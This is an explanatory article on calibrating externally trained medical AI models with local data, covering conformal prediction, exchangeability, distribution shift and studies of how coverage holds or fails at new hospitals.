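# Calibrating an externally trained AI model on local data: distribution shift, conformal prediction and the limits of the guarantee

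## What does a calibration set do, and what does conformal prediction promise?

Local calibration adjusts the uncertainty that a predictive model reports by comparing its outputs with labelled cases from the place where people will use it. The model itself does not change. This matters a great deal in medicine, where hospitals may use a model trained on a large dataset from other hospitals with different patients, equipment and habits. Conformal prediction is one way to make the adjustment. For each new case, it returns a set of possible answers. If one assumption about the data holds, the probability that the set contains the true answer is at least as high as a level the user chose in advance.

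For example, a hospital's dermatology clinic might receive a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The developer trained it on many thousands of images from other countries. The hospital has a few dozen photographs of its own whose diagnoses a pathologist has confirmed. For a new patient, the model gives 55% to an ordinary mole, 25% to melanoma, 12% to a benign keratosis and 8% to the other four diagnoses combined. Those percentages may have matched how often such lesions had each diagnosis in the source cohort (the outside population whose data trained the model), but they may not match at the deployment site (the hospital where doctors now want to use it).

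*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinical workflow as training a model, calibrating it, and then using it on new patients. Each step uses different cases. The model is fitted to the training cases. The calibration cases also have known answers, but they are kept out of training because a model usually makes smaller errors on cases it has already fitted than on new ones. The answers for future patients are not yet known. Kladny and colleagues split a single labelled dataset into training and calibration parts. The dermatology clinic instead uses a model trained on the source cohort and calibrates it on a local calibration set drawn from its own patients.

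### Two meanings of "calibration"

A hospital can calibrate a model in two senses, and getting one of them right does not deliver the other.

In its older and more familiar sense, calibration is a property of predicted probabilities. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the standard definition: the event should occur in about 20% of the cases to which a model assigns a 20% risk, and likewise for every other value. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where X is the model's input, f(X) is the predicted risk and Y is 1 if the event happens. This property is weaker than it sounds, because a model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk satisfies it perfectly but is useless for telling patients apart.

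An analyst can repair miscalibrated probabilities by fitting a curve that converts the model's predicted risk into a corrected one. The simplest method, binning, groups the predictions into ranges and replaces each prediction with the event rate observed in its range. Isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. A logistic correction has two parameters, so it needs fewer cases, but it cannot fix every shape of error. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a system that estimates every five minutes the risk that a cardiac intensive-care patient will deteriorate within twelve hours. Its training data come from one Boston hospital, and its final step is an isotonic correction. If the predicted risks drift away from the outcomes at a new site, the plan is to refit that curve on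 local outcomes and leave the underlying models unchanged.

Conformal calibration produces prediction sets with a stated coverage, which is the share of cases whose set contains the true answer. For the new patient above, the set might be "mole or melanoma". The method doesn't adjust the model's probabilities, so the 25% for melanoma stays at 25% even if it is wrong. Prediction sets are therefore more useful to a clinic that wants to know which diagnoses it can reasonably leave off the list than to one that refers every patient above some risk threshold, which needs calibrated probabilities.

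The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any sample size, but analysts can prove less about the calibration of probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a model's outputs vary continuously, no method can certify from data alone that its average calibration error is close to zero, however many cases the analyst collects. An analyst can certify a low error after grouping the predictions into bins, but a model can have a low binned error and still be badly calibrated within the bins.

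### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Their original version refits the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which is impractical for a large neural network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and colleagues introduced the split version, which needs only one fitted model. Most people now use the split version.

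The recipe is short. In the form that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give it, with α as the error rate the user will tolerate (10% for a 90% target), it runs as follows:

1. Fix the model. Nothing about it changes from here on.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output for a case. For a classifier, a simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
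3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
5. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep each one that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the dermatology clinic wants 90% coverage and uses 19 of its labelled patients as the calibration set. The rank is (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, or the second largest. Suppose the scores run from 0.02, for a patient whose true diagnosis the model gave 98%, to 0.95, for one whose true diagnosis it gave only 5%, and the 18th is 0.82. The clinic then keeps every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 18%. For the new patient, the set includes mole (55%) and melanoma (25%), but not benign keratosis (12%) or the other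 four diagnoses. If the model had given mole 90%, the set would have included only mole.

The formula uses "n+1" because the future patient's score takes a place in the ordering too. With 19 calibration cases there are 20 places, so 90% coverage requires the 18th smallest score as the threshold. Taking 90% of the 19 cases instead gives 17.1, and rounding down to the 17th score would give coverage of only 85%. The formula also fails safely when there are too few calibration cases. With eight cases and a 90% target, it requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains all seven diagnoses.

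The same procedure works for numerical predictions. If the model predicts length of stay, the score can be the absolute error in days. A threshold of three days then turns a prediction of eight days into the interval from five to eleven. With this score, every patient gets an interval of the same width, which is a poor fit if some stays are much harder to predict than others. Dividing the error by an estimate of how noisy each patient's outcome is makes the intervals wider for patients whose stays are harder to predict.

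Surprisingly, the guarantee holds even when the score is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are pure random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of answers, large enough to reach the target coverage but useless. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a method could also achieve coverage trivially by listing every possible label each time. A hospital wants small sets that grow when the case is hard, and these depend on the quality of the model and the score. The conformal step determines how large the sets have to be to reach the target coverage with that model and score.

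### What the 90% averages over

The formal statement of the guarantee is

P(the new case's true answer lies in its prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two scores are tied, the probability exceeds the target of 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1). With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, it is exactly 90%.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage. The probability is an average over both the calibration set and the future patient, with the model held fixed. Suppose the clinic draws 19 labelled patients, computes a threshold, draws one further patient and records whether that patient's set contains the right diagnosis. If it repeats this thousands of times with the same model and 20 new patients each time, the set will contain the right diagnosis in 90% of the rounds.

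In practice, a hospital calibrates once, or occasionally, and then applies the same threshold to every patient. Kladny and colleagues object that the usual reading of the guarantee overlooks this. The hospital gets calibration-conditional coverage, which is the long-run coverage of the one threshold it computed, and this can fall well below 90% when the calibration set is small. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage can be above the target in one group and far below it in another.

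The 90% describes how the procedure performs across patients, not how likely the set for a particular patient is to be right. Suppose a patient's photograph shows a rare kind of lesion on which the model nearly always fails. The procedure still has 90% coverage, but a doctor who knows this would be right to trust that patient's set less than 90%.

### Exchangeability, and why a ranking is enough

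The guarantee requires only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that changing the order of the cases doesn't change their joint probability. If someone shuffled the unmarked files of the 19 calibration patients and the new patient, nothing in the files would help you tell which patient was new.

Independent draws from the same population satisfy the assumption, but independence is not required. If the clinic picks 20 names at random from a fixed register without putting any back, each pick slightly changes the odds for the next, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because every order of the same 20 names is equally likely.

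Exchangeability is easy to break. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that patients go for biopsy only if an examination has already raised suspicion, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general. If the clinic's calibration cases were all biopsied and its future patients include everyone with a mole that worries them, the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

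The coverage guarantee follows from exchangeability. Each of the 20 patients, including the newcomer, has a score for their true diagnosis, although nobody can compute the newcomer's yet. Every order of the patients is equally likely, so, leaving ties aside, the newcomer's score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places from smallest to largest. A diagnosis stays in the set if its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. The true diagnosis therefore stays in exactly when the newcomer's score is among the lowest 18 of the 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. For n calibration patients, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1−α because of the rounding up. Ties cannot lower coverage, because the rule keeps answers that equal the threshold.

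*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) traces both conformal prediction and the rank tests of classical statistics to exchangeability. Both methods use only the order of the numbers, not their sizes, so neither requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

The argument needs only that the score is the same fixed function for all 20 patients, regardless of how accurate the model is or where its training data came from. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that it is sufficient for the training data to be independent of the calibration and future cases, and for those cases to be exchangeable with one another. They also allow a slightly weaker condition, that the calibration and future cases are exchangeable given the training data. Neither condition requires the training cases to resemble the others. This is the central fact for a hospital with an imported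 model, because a model from another continent can still yield valid sets.

The guarantee requires a model that was fixed without using the calibration patients. If the clinic tried five models on its 19 calibration patients and kept the one that gave the smallest sets, its choice would depend on those 19 patients but not on the new one. The 20 files would then no longer be symmetric, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

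### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers usually sort a difference between two populations into one of three types. X stands for the inputs, such as an image or a panel of blood tests, and Y for the outcome or diagnosis.

**Covariate shift** means that the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. Boulanger's example is a specialist cardiac centre whose referred patients have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, than patients at the Boston hospital that supplied the training data. He expects predicted risks at such a centre to rise without a matching rise in actual deterioration. Covariate shift alone would not cause this mismatch in a model that had learned the relation correctly, since patients who looked sicker would really be at higher risk. The mismatch appears when the model is wrong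 in the range where the new patients fall. Castro and colleagues make a similar point about images, that a sound predictor still works after the shift but one that is too simple may not.

Definitions of covariate shift vary. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes using the term for any difference in the inputs, even if their relation to the outcome also changes. This broader definition may well suit real hospitals better, because an unmeasured factor can easily alter both. But the conformal corrections for covariate shift depend on the strict definition, so it is more useful here.

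In **label shift**, the reverse case, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each outcome class, P(X | Y), stays the same. The usual example is disease prevalence, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes as incidence that varies between hospitals or regions. Melanoma might make up 10% of the lesions at a referral centre and 1% at a general clinic, while looking the same in both places. A photograph that indicates a 25% risk of melanoma at the referral centre would then indicate a much lower risk at the clinic.

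**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X). Boulanger imagines a hospital that intervenes earlier than the one in Boston did. A patient with the same readings is then less likely to deteriorate, so the model overestimates the risk for such patients. The relation can also change only because the labelling differs. Castro and colleagues give the example of centres that use different grading scales or employ annotators with different levels of experience, so that the same image gets a different label depending on where it is read.

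Real differences between hospitals rarely fit into just one of these categories, and some fit none of them. For example, a new scanner changes how the same anatomy looks without any change in the patients, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift.

Any of these shifts can occur in two places, with very different effects on a conformal method. The first is between the source cohort and the deployment site. If the dermatology clinic's patients differ from the developer's, the model will probably make larger errors on them. The 19 local scores will then be larger too, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets longer. Coverage stays at 90%, but the clinic gets vaguer answers.

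Shift can also occur between the calibration set and the patients who come later. Suppose the clinic skips local calibration and adopts a threshold that the developer computed on source-cohort cases. If the model is less accurate on the clinic's patients, too many of their scores will rank near the top, and more than 10% of the sets will miss the true diagnosis. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that practitioners tend to watch for shift in the images and overlook it in the labels, although exchangeability has to hold for both. A clinic with the same camera and the same kinds of lesion but a different share of melanomas can also lose the guarantee.

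## Why do a model's uncertainty estimates go wrong at a new site?

A model's predicted risks depend on how common the condition was in the source cohort, which patients doctors referred, which machines took the measurements, what staff recorded and what counted as having the condition. Any of these can differ at a new hospital, and the model cannot detect the difference.

### A different prevalence

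The effect of prevalence is the easiest to calculate exactly. Suppose 30% of the source cohort had the disease, or 300 of every 1,000 patients, and the model gave a risk close to 50% to 7% of the sick patients and 3% of the healthy ones. That is 21 patients from each group, so 50% was correct. At a new hospital where only 10% have the disease and nothing else differs, the same prediction goes to 7% of the 100 sick patients in every 1,000 and 3% of the 900 healthy ones. That is 7 and 27 patients, so the true risk among those given this prediction is 7 out of 34, or about 21%.

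The general rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. If π is the prevalence,

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_source / (1 − π_source)].

Here the prevalence odds fall from 3/7 to 1/9, so every patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.26. A predicted risk of 90% should be 70%, and one of 10% should be just under 3%. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it will treat many people whose real risk is between 21% and 50%.

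This error does not show up in the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most popular measure of a model's quality. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A change in prevalence alone does not affect how the model ranks sick patients relative to healthy ones, so the AUROC stays the same. If the AUROC has clearly fallen at a new hospital, something besides prevalence has changed.

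The formula assumes label shift, meaning that sick patients look the same at both sites and so do healthy ones. This assumption usually fails. For example, a referral centre may see more melanomas because general practitioners have already sent home the patients with obviously harmless moles. The remaining harmless lesions look suspicious, so the 3% in the example would change as well.

### Different patients, instruments, records and definitions

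Case mix, the range of patients that a hospital treats, can make a predicted risk wrong even if the disease behaves identically everywhere. Suppose patients with certain readings have a 10% risk of a complication in their first episode of an illness and a 40% risk in a later one, and the model has no information about earlier episodes. If a fifth of such patients in the source cohort had had the illness before, the model learns their average risk, 16%. At a specialist centre where three-fifths have had it before, the average is 28%, although the risks for first and later episodes are unchanged.

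Pathology laboratories also stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so the same tumour can appear in other colours or at another sharpness. When a neural network is given images unlike those it was trained on, it still has to divide 100% among its possible answers, and nothing forces it to divide that total more evenly. It can therefore be wrong much more often while its confidence stays as high as before.

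In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) applied chronic kidney disease models trained on patients from Vellore, India, to records from a Boston hospital. Seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite, swollen feet and bacteria in the urine, were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. This made all the Boston patients look the same on those inputs. Inputs that appear in both datasets may not match either. The Indian data list blood urea and the Boston data list blood urea nitrogen, which is less than half as large for the same blood sample unless someone converts it.

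The two datasets also defined the outcome differently, and a model can't be calibrated to both definitions at once. The Indian dataset came with a diagnosis for each patient. For Boston, Eniolade counted patients as having the disease if their kidney filtration, estimated from blood tests during one hospital admission, was below 60 mL/min/1.73 m². Doctors normally require at least three months of reduced function before diagnosing chronic kidney disease, so some of the Boston cases may have been temporary kidney injuries.

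In practice these causes occur together, and it is hard to tell afterwards which one made the estimates wrong. In *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, Olde Loohuis, Luijken and colleagues tested in Ghana an existing model that predicts perinatal death (the death of a baby around the time of birth) when the mother has high blood pressure. The AUROC was 0.52. The calibration slope, which measures how much the real log-odds rise when the predicted log-odds rise by one, was 0.08 instead of the ideal 1. At that slope, a woman whose predicted odds are eight times another woman's has real odds only about 18% higher. The researchers list case mix, clinical management and data collection among the possible causes.

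The damage was milder in a study of maternal risk at three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. According to a summary by the physician Yusuf Yesil, *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (2026), the researchers trained a combination of several models on Asian benchmark data and tested it on 382 Nigerian clinical records. The combined model still ranked the women fairly well, with an AUROC that fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which many hospitals would still find acceptable. But its expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies, rose from 0.045 to 0.234, or about 23 percentage points.

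The model also performed much worse than the Nigerian averages among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC there was 0.581, and it flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. The subgroup is small, so this AUROC is very imprecise (95% interval 0.430 to 0.732). Performance also depended on the source cohort. Yesil reports that models trained on one public collection kept an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.816.

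### Prediction sets with an imported threshold

The same changes can make prediction sets miss their target coverage if a hospital reuses the source cohort's threshold instead of computing its own.

Prevalence again allows an exact calculation. Suppose a developer calibrates prediction sets for one disease on a cohort with 10% prevalence. The sets contain the truth for 93.3% of healthy patients but only 60% of sick ones. Overall coverage is the average of the two, weighted by how many patients there are of each kind:

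coverage = (1 − π) × 93.3% + π × 60%.

At 10% prevalence, coverage is 84% (from healthy patients) + 6% (from sick patients) = 90%, which is the target. At a hospital with 40% prevalence, it is 56% + 24% = 80%. The prediction sets now miss the true label 20% of the time instead of 10%, although the model works just as it did before within each group. At 2% prevalence, overall coverage would rise to almost 93%, but coverage for sick patients would still be only 60%.

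Mehrtens and colleagues found uneven coverage when they calibrated a skin-lesion classifier on 500 images. The prediction sets met their overall coverage target on test images from the same collection, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for each of the other six classes, including melanoma. A clinic that used the same classifier and threshold but saw a smaller proportion of ordinary moles would therefore fall below the target overall.

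For shifts of any kind there is a limit on how much coverage can change. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Coverage is itself the probability of an event, namely that the true answer's nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, then

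|coverage at the new site − coverage in the source cohort| ≤ total variation distance between the two distributions of scores.

In the example above, prevalence changed by 30 percentage points, so the score distributions can be at most 0.30 apart. Coverage could therefore have changed by at most 30 points, and it changed by 10.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version that needs no assumption about how the cases relate to one another. For each of the n calibration cases, they measure how much the distribution of the whole sequence of scores would change if that case swapped places with the new one. The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. If they are independent but not exchangeable, each distance can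 be up to twice the distance between the two individual cases, so the fixed-threshold argument gives a tighter limit. The general version is for data where that argument fails, such as repeated readings from the same patient.

Neither version is much use as a safety check. The scores are those of the true answers, so a hospital needs labelled cases of its own to estimate the distance, and it could use those cases to compute a new threshold instead.

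The bound does explain why some large shifts do no harm, because it depends only on the scores. If a clinic's new camera puts a black border around every photograph, the old and new images are always distinguishable, so the distance between the two sets is 1. But if the model ignores the border, the scores and coverage stay the same. Barber and colleagues make the same point about drift in features that are irrelevant to the prediction.

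A shift can even raise coverage if the new cases are easier to predict. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows this in a simulation where the input X lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome is random noise around zero with standard deviation 1 + X, so outcomes are harder to predict at larger X. With 500 calibration cases spread evenly over the range, a 90% target gave intervals of ±2.51. The test cases then came from a distribution concentrated at lower values of X, and coverage was 94.6%. Calibrating on cases from that distribution narrowed the intervals to ±2.13 and brought coverage back to 90%.

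Overcoverage has a downside, since the imported intervals were 18% wider than they needed to be. If the shift ran the other way, with the narrower intervals applied to the evenly spread cases, coverage would be about 84% by the same formula. Both are pure covariate shifts, so knowing the type of shift is not enough to tell whether coverage will go up or down.

### Tests on outside data

Outside medicine, Barber and colleagues ran standard conformal prediction on records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage dropped far below the 90% target over a long stretch of the data as conditions drifted. A version that gave more weight to recent observations stayed close to the target. Drift at one site differs somewhat from a move between sites, but in both cases coverage falls because the threshold is based on cases unlike the current ones.

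Mehrtens and colleagues provide the clearest medical demonstration, because they separate a change of clinic from a change in the labels. They used CAMELYON17, a set of 50 microscope slides from five clinics on which experts had marked the tumour regions. They cut the slides into small square patches and trained five neural networks to tell tumour from normal tissue on patches from three of the clinics. They then drew 1,000 calibration patches at random, ten times for each network, and averaged the results. On held-out patches from the same three clinics, the networks were 97.6% accurate and the prediction sets had the intended coverage.

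On patches from the other two clinics, coverage fell below the target, and recalibrating on 1,000 patches from those clinics restored it. Mehrtens and colleagues also resampled the test patches from the original clinics to change the share that contained tumour. Coverage still missed the target, even though every image was of a familiar kind.

They plot these results as curves and give no figures for how much coverage was lost. The evidence is also narrower than the number of patches suggests, because patches from one slide share its stain and scanner, and the whole shifted sample comes from two clinics. So the experiment shows convincingly that both kinds of shift can break the guarantee, but it is a poor guide to how much coverage a typical hospital would lose.

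The Indian dataset in Eniolade's kidney study has 400 patients, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained five models on 279 of them, calibrated prediction sets with a 90% target on another 60, and tested on the remaining 61. The outside group was 97 patients, 23 of whom counted as having the disease, from a small demonstration extract of the Boston hospital's records.

| Model | Coverage, 61 patients in India | Coverage, 97 patients in Boston | Boston patients with an empty set |
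|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 0 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 19 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 96.7% | 22.7% | 51 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 6 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 1 |

The difference in prevalence cannot explain this. The random forest's prediction sets missed the true label for only two of the 61 Indian patients. Even if both were healthy, reweighting to the Boston prevalence would leave coverage at about 93%. A change in prevalence alone would also not lower the AUROC from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, a range in which the models barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

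The logistic regression may have gone wrong by predicting kidney disease for every Boston patient. Each patient's prediction set contained exactly one answer, and 23.7% of the sets were correct, the same as the share of patients who had the disease. The model's calibration error in Boston, after a correction fitted on Indian data, was 0.76, about what it would be if every patient were given a risk near 100% when 24% have the disease.

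The prediction sets gave little warning of this. None of the five models gave any Boston patient a set with both answers, although sets should ideally grow when a model is unreliable. Some sets were empty instead. This can happen when a model was so accurate on the calibration cases that the threshold is very strict. For example, if the threshold requires a probability of at least 95% and the model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, the set includes neither. A hospital could treat an empty set as a warning, but XGBoost produced one for 51 of the 97 patients and logistic regression produced none.

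The study is weak evidence about real deployments. Few hospitals would use a model with seven of its 24 inputs filled in with constants, and the Indian data were so easy that all five models ranked the test patients perfectly. Eniolade presents it as a stress test rather than a formal validation, which seems right. The study does show that a 90% coverage guarantee at one hospital does not ensure any minimum coverage at another.

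In a lymphoma study, by contrast, coverage held despite evidence of a shift between datasets. Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, trained a model on one dataset to sort diffuse large B-cell lymphomas into three molecular subtypes from 20 measurements of gene activity. They used the same dataset to build prediction sets with a 95% coverage target, then applied them to 789 tumour samples from a second dataset. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two datasets came from the same distribution (p = 0.017). Coverage was 96.7% on the second dataset, slightly higher than the 95.2% on held-out samples from the first.

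The model alone named the wrong subtype for 129 of the 789 samples, while the sets made only 26 errors. This difference does not by itself show a large gain in accuracy, because a set counts as an error only if it leaves out the true subtype. About 38% of the samples got a set with two or three subtypes, including 77 sets that listed all three and so could not have been wrong.

The sets were still useful. For 482 samples, the set contained only one subtype, and at most 26 of those answers (about 5%) were wrong, whereas the model was wrong on 16% of all samples. Of the 129 samples the model got wrong, 112 had a set that marked them as uncertain. A doctor could reasonably have relied on the single answers and sent the other samples for further tests.

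Coverage probably held despite the detectable shift because the shift hardly affected the model's errors. The model alone was wrong on 16.25% of the held-out samples from the first dataset and 16.35% of those from the second. Both datasets came from the same kind of preserved biopsy and the same measuring chip. With hundreds of samples, a test can detect differences far too small to matter to the predictions. Its p-value measures the evidence that the inputs differ, but coverage depends on whether the scores differ.

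### Does conformal prediction itself protect against shift?

Papangelou and colleagues write that the lymphoma result proves their classifier can generalise to data with a different distribution and demonstrates the robustness of conformal classifiers. They also cite Kasa and colleagues, who found that distribution shifts frequently violate the coverage guarantee. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and theory supports the second. The lymphoma result comes from one dataset on which the scores barely changed, so it can't show what happens when they change more.

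The robustness claim seems attractive partly because of the nonconformity score, which Papangelou and colleagues describe as an indication of "how strange an instance is compared with other instances". If that were literally true, a patient unlike any in the source cohort would get a high score, and the method would automatically warn of shift.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects to descriptions of this kind in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, though she does not name specific papers. She argues that the usual score does not compare the case with the training data. Suppose someone at the dermatology clinic uploads a photograph of a tattoo and the model gives "mole" 97%. The score for "mole" is then 0.03, which is very low, and the set contains only "mole". The input is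 very unusual, but the score does not reflect this because it depends only on the 97%.

Hullman also criticises a prominent *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023), though for a different claim. Banerji and colleagues argued that developers usually maximise average accuracy and that clinical tools need personalised measures of uncertainty. They recommended conformal prediction for this purpose. The University of Southampton's announcement (2023) quoted their call for tools that "recognize the distinctiveness of each individual patient". Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* that a model can be accurate on average and highly uncertain about particular people or groups.

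Hullman agrees that doctors need to know when a prediction is uncertain, but she objects that conformal prediction does not provide this for individual patients, because its 90% coverage is an average over patients. A fully individual guarantee would require 90% coverage among patients with exactly the same inputs, whatever those inputs are, and no method can provide that without further assumptions.

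The personal claim and the robustness claim are closely related. If the sets had 90% coverage at every value of the inputs, average coverage would stay at least 90% however a hospital's mix of patients changed, so covariate shift would be harmless. But nobody can guarantee coverage at every value without assumptions, so nobody can guarantee this protection without them either. Even personal coverage would not help if the relation between inputs and outcome changed, as it does when two hospitals define a disease differently.

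Some conformal methods keep their coverage under certain shifts, for instance by reweighting the source data, but the user has to specify something about the shift. Hullman writes that there is no "knowledge-free" way around violations of the usual assumptions. Even the least demanding approach that she knows of, by Gibbs and colleagues, requires the user to choose in advance the class of shifts to guard against.

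She is nearly as critical of the sceptics. She notes that some papers call conformal sets unreliable under shifts in inputs and labels and for subsets of the data, which gives the impression that the simplest version of the method is the only one. That description closely fits the abstract of Mehrtens and colleagues, although she does not name them either. Her criticism is a little harsh on them, since they do mention remedies for both problems. They object that the remedies need additional labelled cases, sometimes enough for a separate calibration set for every class and patient group, and that hospitals often don't have these cases.

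## Does local calibration work when the model was trained elsewhere?

A hospital can use its own labelled cases to get valid prediction sets from a model trained on a completely different population. The sets may be too large to be useful, though, because calibration only moves a threshold and does not make the model more accurate.

### Why the training data can come from anywhere

The ranking argument for conformal prediction needs one fixed score function for all patients. An imported model's scores depend on its source cohort, since a different cohort would have produced a different model. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore fix the score function by conditioning on the training data, which means taking the source cohort as given and considering only what can still vary.

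Once the source cohort is given, the model and the formula for the nonconformity score are fixed. The ranking argument then gives the 90% coverage, provided that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable. This is true for every source cohort the developer could have collected, so it is also true on average over them.

No step in conformal calibration compares the source cohort with the local patients. The developer could have trained the model on simulated data, or on data from children even though the hospital treats adults. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the model doesn't have to be correct either.

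However, the training data must not contain anything that sets the calibration patients apart from the new one. A hospital that contributed records to the source cohort could easily break this condition by calibrating on patients whose records helped to train the model. The model will make smaller errors on them than on new patients, so the threshold will be too strict. The risk is greater with large models trained on public image collections, because the hospital may not know which images the developer used.

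### What a poor model costs

The size of the prediction sets, which *eCP* (2026) calls their efficiency, depends on how informative the model is. With 19 patients and a threshold score of 0.82, the dermatology clinic kept every diagnosis to which the model gave at least 18%. If a worse model had given the true diagnosis of several patients almost no probability, and the threshold had been 0.97, the clinic would have had to keep every diagnosis with at least 3%. A patient with 55% for a mole, 25% for melanoma and 12% for a benign keratosis would then get all three, plus any of the other four that reached 3%. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would need to contain about 6.3 of the seven diagnoses on average to reach 90% coverage.

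*Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) measured this effect on nine image-classification tasks, using tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It calibrated three existing medical models, one for each kind of image, on an average of 16 labelled images per diagnosis. The models picked the right answer only 50.1% of the time, averaged over diagnoses. Coverage was still 89.4% against a target of 90%, but the average set contained four answers. Raising the target to 95% increased the average to 4.8 answers.

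Calibration cannot improve on that 50.1%, because it doesn't change the model's first choice for any image. A hospital that needs one answer per patient can use the procedure only to identify which answers to distrust.

### Brain-scan reference intervals

In *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples*, Chen, Seidlitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of local calibration, because they compared it with several alternatives at many sample sizes. A reference interval is the range that contains a stated share of healthy people's values, like the normal range printed beside a blood-test result. Chen and colleagues built reference intervals for the thickness of the right entorhinal cortex, a brain region that thins early in Alzheimer's disease. Thickness varies with age and sex, so the interval's upper and lower limits are curves. Measurements also vary between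 scanners, so curves from one study can be badly wrong for another.

Their method, ReForm, keeps the shape of the imported curves and moves each one up or down by a constant. For each healthy person in the local calibration set, it computes how far the measured thickness lies below the lower curve, with a negative distance if the thickness lies above it. With n local scans and an error rate α split equally between the two sides, the lower curve moves by the distance at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α/2)⌉, counting from the smallest. The upper curve moves by the same rule, using distances above it. The interval widens if the distance is positive and narrows if it is negative. Besides its own scans, the hospital needs only the imported curves, so nobody has to share the reference patients' data.

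In the first experiment, the curves came from 1,032 cognitively normal people in one study, scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.0 tesla. The local population was 488 cognitively normal people in another study, scanned at 3.0 tesla. Chen and colleagues drew a calibration set at random from the 488, tested the interval on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

Only 5% of healthy people should fall outside a 95% interval. With the unadjusted curves, a median of 53.8% fell outside and would have had an abnormal result. With 40 local scans, the false-positive rate dropped to 10.4% when new curves were fitted to those scans alone, and to 4.2% with ReForm. Refitting did worse because 40 scans are too few to learn how thickness changes with age, while ReForm takes that pattern from the reference study and estimates only two constants. With 400 local scans, ReForm's advantage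 was small.

| Source of the imported curves | Interval | Local scans | Target | ReForm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another study, 1.0 tesla | 95% | 40 | 5% | 4.2% | 10.4% (refitting) |
| Another study, 1.0 tesla | 95% | 400 | 5% | 4.5% | 5.7% (refitting) |
| Another study, 1.0 tesla | 90% | 120 | 10% | 9.8% | 12.0% (harmonisation) |
| Same study, 1.5 tesla | 95% | 400 | 5% | 4.5% | 8.0% (harmonisation) |
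| Same study, 1.5 tesla | 99% | 400 | 1% | 1.1% | 3.4% (harmonisation) |
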